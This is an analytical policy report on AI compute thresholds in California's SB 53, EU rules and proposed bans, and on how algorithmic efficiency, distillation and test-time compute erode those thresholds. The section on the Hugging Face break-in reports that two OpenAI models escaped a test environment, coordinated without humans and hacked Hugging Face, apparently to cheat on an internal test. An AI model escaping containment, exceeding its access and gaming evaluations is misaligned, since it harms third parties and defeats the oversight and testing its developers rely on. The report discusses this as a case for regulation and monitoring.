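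Supporters of such laws want them to produce evidence before governments adopt stricter rules. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and officials check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory disclosure the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A global enforcer that relied on a prohibition would have to set its compute threshold without this period of learning, or do the learning before the prohibition began.

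### What counts towards the total

The 2023 US executive order referred to the operations used to train a model but did not mention later changes to it. Developers now do so much training after the main run that this omission would matter.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider adds up all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialised material. A different company that later modifies the model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is more than 10²⁵ FLOP of extra training.

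SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" (Davis Polk, 2025). If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could evade the threshold by stopping the main run just short of it and finishing the training afterwards.

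The California Department of Technology publishes a separate definition of "frontier developer" alongside the first. A company qualifies only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover a startup that downloads a public model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²² of its own. This spares small firms, but the wording seems to leave a gap. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company continued the training with 5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would cross the threshold, but neither company would have crossed it alone.

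None of these laws imposes duties based on the amount of inference. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10²⁶ operations to process 500 trillion tokens for customers, and none of those operations count towards a threshold. Under the European rule on synthetic data, whether computation counts depends on its purpose. Generating private pages to train another model adds to that model's total, but generating the same pages for a customer doesn't add to any total.

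*Beyond Training* illustrates how much capability this omission could let through. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that tries many answers or reasons for longer. The reduction will vary by task, but even a tenfold reduction would let a model match the capability of one just above California's 10²⁶ threshold with only about 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which is Europe's threshold.

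### California's yearly review

The legislators who wrote SB 53 expected its definitions to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the meanings of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law gives it five things to consider:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.
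2. The views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will apply to them.
4. How simple it is to work out whether the law applies.
5. Whether someone other than the developer can check the answer.

The last three favour training compute over tests of ability, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave. Under the first, if Congress adopted the threshold in Anthropic's draft, the department would probably have to recommend cutting California's by a factor of ten.

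None of the five concerns how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model. The department is instructed to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" of AI development, which is a relative test. If the leading companies started using 10²⁸ operations, the department could reasonably raise the threshold so that the law did not cover everyone behind them. If a company reached the frontier with 5 × 10²⁵, the department would have to lower the threshold to include it. Both could happen in the same year, in which case no single threshold would be right.

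The department can only advise, so the Legislature has to pass a new law for every change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power along with other provisions that opponents disliked. If the Legislature acted on the first recommendations, a bill the governor signed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

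The department stopped taking public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and before Anthropic revealed how little computation many of its models had used. The department can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

### Leading models below 10²⁶

Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the best evidence that a threshold at that number misses important models. Smaller and cheaper models would fall below it in any case, but the Claude models below it included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate the computation used for Claude.

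A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that McCandlish, like his colleague Jared Kaplan, wants regulators to look beyond the size of a single training run. He also said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, its abilities may improve even faster without much larger runs.

He gave no figure for any particular model, so it is unclear how far below 10²⁶ a threshold would have to be to include the important ones. But Anthropic should know its own totals, and he acknowledged that publishing even this much would help competitors. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret, so outside organisations have to estimate which models exceed a threshold. The disclosure suggests that some of their estimates have been too high.

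SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure. The word "most" allows for some larger models, and a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ is a frontier developer. But in September 2025 legislators excluded models below the threshold, so the duties that apply to a particular frontier model would not cover a smaller one from the same company, even if the smaller one were more capable.

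A prohibition at 10²⁶ would have had a more serious gap. It would have allowed the Claude models trained below that number, including the ones that advanced the state of the art. It would have stopped some developers from using more computation without stopping AI capabilities from advancing. The prohibition at 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose might have stopped these models, but only by forbidding training on a scale that dozens of other models had already reached.

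### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had worked together through message boards, with no human involved. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), although a law on frontier AI might be expected to cover such an event.

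There are two explanations of what the state meant. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold of 10²⁶, according to the Chinese report of his remarks. The other explanation is that the incident did too little harm. Companies generally have 15 days to report a loss of control that leads to injuries or damages, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

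The definition of harm is the more likely reason. The Act's clause on loss of control is narrower than that summary and requires death or bodily injury. The models broke into a company's systems, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt, so the incident would fall outside the clause even if OpenAI had trained both models with 10²⁷ operations. The phrase "reporting threshold" also fits a test of harm better than a test of size. The law uses both kinds of threshold, which may have caused the confusion.

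McCandlish's explanation could also be true. If the models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would have excluded them on that ground too. But OpenAI has not published how many operations they used, and McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. He had grounds to say that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, but not that it had missed these two.

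Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would have brought more models under the law but would not have made this incident reportable. Anthropic's draft bill would have had the same gap, because it combined the lower threshold with a definition of harm that Cimino said came directly from California law. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider that definition. Mowshowitz thinks it always set the bar for harm too high, and that the Hugging Face case makes this easier to show.

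OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, responded by asking California to extend the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, with stronger security throughout. It said its own new safeguards had been very costly and caused delays. One expert Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find such safeguards harder to afford. Whatever the motive, an enforcer trying to prevent harm would find monitoring during development much more useful than a report 15 days after somebody had been injured.

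### Ordinary models above 10²⁵

A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that nobody considers exceptional. The number of models above 10²³ FLOP rose from two in 2017 to more than 200 within a decade. Counts from mid-2025 put 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and 33 at or above 10²⁵, but they come from different sources, and secrecy about training makes both uncertain. If both counts are right, lowering a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ at that time would have covered one and a half to three times as many models.

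Cheaper computation would raise the numbers even if no company increased its budget. If prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations will eventually cost $7 million, their figure for a run of 10²⁵:

years until 10²⁶ costs $7 million = 2.1 × log₂(10) ≈ 7

So after seven years, a budget that initially bought 10²⁵ operations would buy 10²⁶, and a threshold set at 10²⁶ would cover any developer who spent that much. If budgets also doubled every year, the computation a developer could afford would grow about 2.8-fold annually, and the tenfold increase would take two and a quarter years.

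The law firm Orrick warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that continued investment and faster hardware could bring developers under SB 53 whom the law was not meant to cover, and it presents the yearly review as the safeguard. If a prohibition used a fixed threshold, the same growth would make it restrict ordinary projects as well as the few extraordinary ones it was aimed at.

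David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, makes this objection to Anthropic's bill. In an October post on X, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies at the frontier, but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure. On 30 November, Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals, so a rule meant for the leaders could strengthen their position.

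His point about cost is sound for a threshold based on compute alone. If evaluation and reporting cost $2 million, they would add less than 3 per cent to the $70 million chip cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations, but nearly 30 per cent to the $7 million chip cost of a run of 10²⁵.

However, the framework behind the bill also has a company-size test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt however large its models were. In California, by contrast, smaller frontier developers have some duties, and the revenue test only adds more for large companies. Cimino called the draft bill a translation of the framework's ideas.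 If the final version keeps the size test, most small developers would have little to fear from it at first.

Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. A company that earned $60 million from AI and doubled that every year would pass $500 million in just over three years. By then it would no longer be small, but it might still be far from the frontier. Fixed dollar thresholds have the same problem as fixed compute thresholds, because more companies pass both as the economy grows.

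McCandlish's statement, four days after Sacks's second intervention, amounts to Anthropic's reply. Anthropic had called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and he considered this reasonable. He believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, so more of them fall between the two thresholds.

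That weakens the suspicion that Anthropic chose 10²⁵ to burden its rivals, but does not rule it out, since a company of Anthropic's size can afford to comply. It also shows why the gap between 10²⁵ and the largest training runs matters less than Sacks suggests. A model can be at the frontier with far less computation than the largest one uses. If some models that advanced the state of the art used less than 10²⁶, a regulator who raised the threshold to 10²⁷ to spare smaller developers would miss them.

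Anthropic does not expect the 10²⁵ threshold to last either. Its framework says dangerous models may come to need less computation, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. The European Commission can already designate a model below its threshold or exempt a weak one above it. California's definition depends on compute alone, so officials there cannot do either unless the Legislature changes the law.

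### California's response

By the autumn of 2026, Newsom was ready to go beyond the law he had signed a year earlier. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued in September, cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons, as well as AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. The order led to a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November.

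*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prove they could contain and shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown, a power that *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (LAist, 2026) calls a kill switch. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input.

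These main recommendations do not include a new compute threshold. Better reporting would directly address the Hugging Face gap, and standards for all companies would cover capable models that use little computation. Those standards would also make the law much broader. SB 53 did not cover developers below 10²⁶ operations, but baseline standards would apply even to companies that had never trained a model with close to that much computation. The burden on them would depend on how demanding the standards are for a company whose models pose little risk.

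These are still proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on them with the Legislature from January. They think California might also consider limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, as Larsen and Dean suggest. In Congress, a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would treat recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

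A cap on recursive self-improvement would go further than any duty in the present laws, because it would let the state forbid a kind of AI development before it had hurt anyone. Companies could still earn as much as they liked and, judging by the summary, buy as many chips as they liked. But officials could not apply the cap by counting operations. AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, so someone would have to decide how much of the work people must do for a successor system to count as a human design.

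## How fast better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

How long any of these thresholds stays useful depends on how quickly better methods reduce the computation behind a dangerous ability. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

compute after *t* years = *C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ

so the requirement falls tenfold every

ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years

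Nobody knows *g* at all precisely. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 1 year | 10²³ |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

California needs about a year to turn a recommendation into law. In that year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a third at the lowest rate and to a sixtieth at the highest. A legislature can probably keep up with the lowest rate but not the highest.

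### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3× comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted an equation in which a model's loss depends on its size and its training data:

loss = *A* ÷ (effective parameters)^α + *B* ÷ (effective tokens)^β

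The "effective" number of parameters or tokens is the true number multiplied by a factor that grows steadily with the model's publication date. If a 1-billion-parameter model from 2020 predicts text as well as a 2-billion-parameter model from 2018 trained on the same data, the factor for parameters has doubled in two years. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rates of the two factors add together. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation, and in the one they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. This is a gain of 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×.

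The study covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date, which is plainly untrue. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, as 1.5× to 64× in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also led the work on the MIRI agreement, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, he listed the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute. The slope of a line through those records gives the yearly gain for that score. A weighted average of the slopes was 57×, and their median was 16×.

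Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit the faster rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests. But the slopes for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, because a single unusual model can change the slope of a line fitted to few points. As Scher acknowledges, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. The gap arose because Grok's developer had used more compute than it needed, not because anyone had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

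One commenter on the post thought such a wide spread made the method unreliable, but agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. The commenter forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about thirteenfold in the following year. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Newer models may also look better than they are because developers train them on material that resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Meta's older Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure internet forum posts from 2008, but no test measures that. An enforcer who relies on the average rate of progress could therefore overestimate or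 underestimate how fast the compute needed for a particular danger falls. If developers improve their data for coding, the compute needed for cyberattacks may fall faster than the average, while the compute needed for an ability that nobody trains for may hardly fall at all.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the trend. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without each of the main innovations of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The total was still below a hundredfold after they added other researchers' estimates for innovations that Gundlach's team had not tested.

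Most of the missing gain seems to depend on size. Before 2017, researchers mostly used a design called an LSTM, which processes text one token after another. In the smallest experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did, and the advantage grew as the models got larger. If the trend continued up to the largest compute budgets typical of 2023, switching to transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

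The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But it raises doubt about every estimate that tracks the leading models over time. Developers kept making their models bigger, so an old invention could seem to deliver new gains each year. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, ever larger transformers appear to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

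If this is right, a ban on larger training runs would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a fixed compute limit would stay effective for longer than past trends suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that capabilities could stagnate without more compute to use new methods, but adds that researchers who faced a lasting limit might develop methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

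Data is the other candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical training method and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the newest data and method improved efficiency over the oldest by only 1.57× a year. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains, which fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Most of the collections also select from the same stock of web pages, which limits how much better selection can help.

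Ho's current best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, including improvements made after pretraining, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. He admits that this estimate looks strange, because almost six years of 10× gains would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and the advantages of scale each explain part of the gap, but is unsure that they explain all of it.

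Prices give a rough check on the lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running models to reach a given test score falls by 5× to 10× a year, of which better algorithms account for about 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4×. But a change that makes a model cheaper to run doesn't always make it cheaper to train, and the agreement may be partly due to chance.

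### Which rate suits a legal line

An enforcer wants to know the least compute with which anyone could reach a forbidden capability. Scher calls the fall in this minimum "catch-up progress". It differs from frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve through better algorithms if compute grew at an assumed rate. Catch-up progress is closer to what a legal limit has to account for, because it includes every method open to a latecomer, even copying the leader.

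Developers usually copy a model's capabilities by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". This is much easier than learning the same things from raw text. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a student called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Under the European rules, the teacher's training compute would not count towards the student's total.

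However, distillation requires a model to copy. It lowers the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but does much less to produce an ability that no model has yet. If a prohibition stopped everyone from training the first dangerous model, latecomers would have nothing to copy, and the required compute would probably fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest. The catch-up rate therefore applies to abilities that current models already have. For an ability beyond them, the slower estimates by Ho and colleagues or Gundlach and colleagues may be a better guide, though a new invention could still cause a sudden drop.

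If an enforcer kept a superintelligence for itself but let the public use it, people could train a forbidden AI on any of its answers, which would give them the teacher model they otherwise lack. The enforcer could reduce this risk by offering finished products, such as medicines, instead of conversation.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar division between leaders and latecomers in data on 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They estimate that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. These figures suggest that a compute limit would be more effective at preventing record performance than at keeping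 other developers from reaching levels already achieved.

The leaders may since have become less dependent on compute. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that better methods now move the frontier too. Even in the earlier data, Mertens and colleagues found that a single company could release two models that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. An average rate doesn't show such cases, and an enforcer has to worry about the most efficient developer.

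If an enforcer misjudges this rate, its compute limit will soon be badly wrong. Suppose it lowers the limit threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. After four years the limit is (10 ÷ 3)⁴, or about 120, times too high and allows dangerous models. If the enforcer instead lowers the limit tenfold a year while efficiency improves threefold, the limit ends up 120 times too low and prohibits much harmless work. Estimates of the rate differ by at least as much as these two figures, so an enforcer could not simply announce a timetable and would have to keep testing what small models can do.

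### From a data centre to one graphics card

Barnett suggests a point at which limits on compute would probably stop working altogether, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A good card performs about 6 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, or 2 × 10²¹ in a year. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 50,000, which takes

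ln 50,000 ÷ ln *g* years

The table also shows when running 16 H100s for a year, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, would be enough to reach the ability. The MIRI agreement would let people keep that many H100s without registering them. The last column assumes that cards improve too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5× a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one consumer card is enough | Years for one card if cards also improve |
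|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

So the answer for one present-day card is roughly ten, five or three years. These estimates assume that the trend continues smoothly through a factor of 50,000, and there are several reasons it may not.

Memory could limit training on a consumer card before computation does. By the usual rule, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on about 67 billion tokens. Standard training methods store around 16 bytes per parameter, or 80 gigabytes for this model, and consumer cards usually have 32 or less. Programmers can save memory by storing less and recalculating more, but training then takes longer.

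Better algorithms may not be able to reduce the data a capability needs as far as they reduce the calculation. A model that can design a pathogen has to learn a good deal of biology, which takes some minimum amount of text. There may also be a minimum size for a model with that ability, however it is trained. If a dangerous ability needs at least 10²³ FLOP by any method, a compute limit set just below that number could last indefinitely. But nobody knows what these minimums are, so no enforcer can rely on a limit lasting.

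The fastest rate comes from Scher's figures, which cover the shortest period, about two and a half years in which developers adopted reasoning models and learned to distil them. Developers may not find improvements of that size every year. The 3× estimate draws on more than a decade of models, which makes it a safer basis for a ten-year forecast, although it leaves out the methods that have recently mattered most.

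Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A consumer graphics card could do that much computation in under three weeks. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but similar tools might help someone design one, and a compute limit meant for general-purpose models would miss them even if algorithms never improved.

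### Spending more on the answer than on the training

A finished model can also make up for less training by reasoning for longer or by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then after *k* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, so 99 failures matter little unless they alert the system's owner. Someone who asks for 100 ways to grow a virus has to test them in a laboratory.

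Reasoning at length has a similar effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. *Beyond Training* adds that people can make a model more capable without further training by giving it tools and a lasting memory.

Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from moving compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of its predecessor's training compute, but Scher notes that it takes more compute to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers. His estimates use such models' best scores and ignore the extra running compute. He argues that this compute usually costs little compared with what a criminal could afford, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic in the comments replied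 that today's models are still far from being able to do catastrophic tasks, and that running costs matter for the hardest work they can now do.

An enforcer's options depend on how much a catastrophic task costs to run. If the task takes thousands of chips for weeks, only a large cluster could perform it, and Barnett observes that officials might already be monitoring such clusters. An enforcer could not spot a $24 task among ordinary requests, so it would have to keep people from getting the model itself. It would then need a lower limit on training compute to make up for what users could add later.

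### What it takes to discover a better algorithm

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a limit on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Barnett used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

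Most of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a modern consumer graphics card could repeat them in about a week. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics in a more efficient order and can be tested without a full training run. A few of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s for a short time.

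Barnett then asked which innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. About half could have been if nobody had been able to use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and a limit of eight H100s gives about the same result. The MIRI agreement allows 16 unregistered H100s, which would have been enough for at least as many of the innovations. This helps to explain why the agreement bans the research as well as the large training runs.

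Experiments are getting bigger, however. Among innovations that took significant computation, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and limits at those levels would start to slow research. The figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies kept secret, so past progress took more compute than they show. But researchers with less compute would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas they could test on small models.

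Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents research from a University of Chicago group. The group reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and concluded that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. This seems to contradict Barnett, but the transformer shows how both could be right. Its inventors needed very little compute to show that it worked, while developers needed much larger runs to learn that its advantage kept growing.

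Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods may look useless, or even harmful, in small models. Anyone who obeyed a strict compute limit would miss those methods, including researchers who might otherwise have published them. The limit would do less to prevent the discovery of methods that already help in small experiments, as better data selection often does. A compute limit can therefore slow, but not stop, the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective.

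### Who meets the danger first

Cheaper training also helps the developers who spend the most. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. So when a company that spends $1 million reaches the level that a company spending $100 million used to have, the bigger spender has moved ahead.

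It follows that the largest developers will usually be the first to train a model with a new dangerous ability. Others will follow, but later, and Pilz and colleagues want the leaders to use the interval to test the model, warn governments and build defences. If everyone learns of new methods at once and budgets stay the same, the interval is

warning time = ln (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln *g*

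If a leader can train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴, a 3× yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would let the follower copy the leader's first dangerous model after 4.2 years. At 10× a year the delay is two years, and at 60× it is just over one. Leaders can lengthen the delay by keeping their methods secret. They have also been raising their compute budgets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

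Defence against hacking is the best example of this idea. A company with the strongest model could find and fix flaws in common software before weaker models could find them. A leader with more chips could also run many copies of its model at once, which would help even if followers' models were nearly as good.

Several things could use up the warning time. Developers may not notice what their model can do until they have released it. They may publish its parameters, or someone may steal them, and then followers need no training run. Performance may also reach a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now gives a leader almost no advantage. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, followers will eventually reach it, and safety will depend on whether defence is easier than attack.

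Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. A defender also has to manufacture the cure and get it to people. They advise governments to watch for abilities that favour the attacker and restrict their spread early. They support concentrating oversight on the largest developers "at least for a time".

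A fixed compute limit that applies to everyone therefore has a problem. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP is prohibited and a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶, the leader can't train the model today, which removes the risk that the leader itself causes a catastrophe. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by 3× a year, anyone with 10²⁴ FLOP can lawfully train the model in 4.2 years. That is the same date as without the prohibition, unless the prohibition has slowed research. By then nobody will have studied such a model or used it to build defences, as they could have if the leader had trained it earlier.

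Whether the delay is worth losing the warning depends on how people use the delay. Four years might be enough to secure important software or stockpile protective equipment, even if nobody has seen the dangerous model. An enforcer that kept stronger models for itself could have both the warning and the delay, but a coalition that obeyed its own limit could not.

### When AI does the research

How fast the line erodes and how much warning time there is both depend on the pace of research, which AI has started to speed up. If research on algorithms went twice as fast, a yearly gain of *g* would become *g*². A gain of 3× would become 9×, and the compute a capability needs would fall tenfold in less than 13 months instead of 25.

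The acceleration has so far been smaller than that. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI lets engineers work about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still have to wait for chips. If algorithmic progress alone sped up by 20 per cent, a gain of 3× a year would become about 3.7×. But AI's share of the work is growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed very demanding tasks on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year before.

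Progress could speed itself up if better AI found better algorithms, which then produced better AI. Ho describes the condition with a number, *r*, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. In the simplest model, progress speeds up without limit when *r* is greater than 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many of them use an efficiency growth rate of 3× a year, so *r* would be larger if the true rate were 10×. But they also include gains that may have come from bigger training runs rather than from research, and correcting for this would make *r* smaller.

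Ho leans towards thinking that a compute shortage would prevent the most extreme outcome, but he puts the chance of efficiency improving by five orders of magnitude within a year of AI taking over the research at about 15 per cent. That would reduce the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run to 10²¹ FLOP, which a single graphics card could supply.

A shortage of data might slow the process instead, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would probably not stop progress from accelerating. Patel and Han's results are consistent with that. They pass on a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data were the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of data and keeping the selection that worked best.

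The effect on defence is less certain. Under the formula, doubling the speed of research halves the warning time. AI would also help defenders find and repair software flaws faster, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials or the building of vaccine factories. If a few leading companies ran the AI researchers and kept the results private, their lead could grow and the access effect would weaken. Followers would catch up sooner if everyone could use AI researchers, or if the leaders had to publish what they found.

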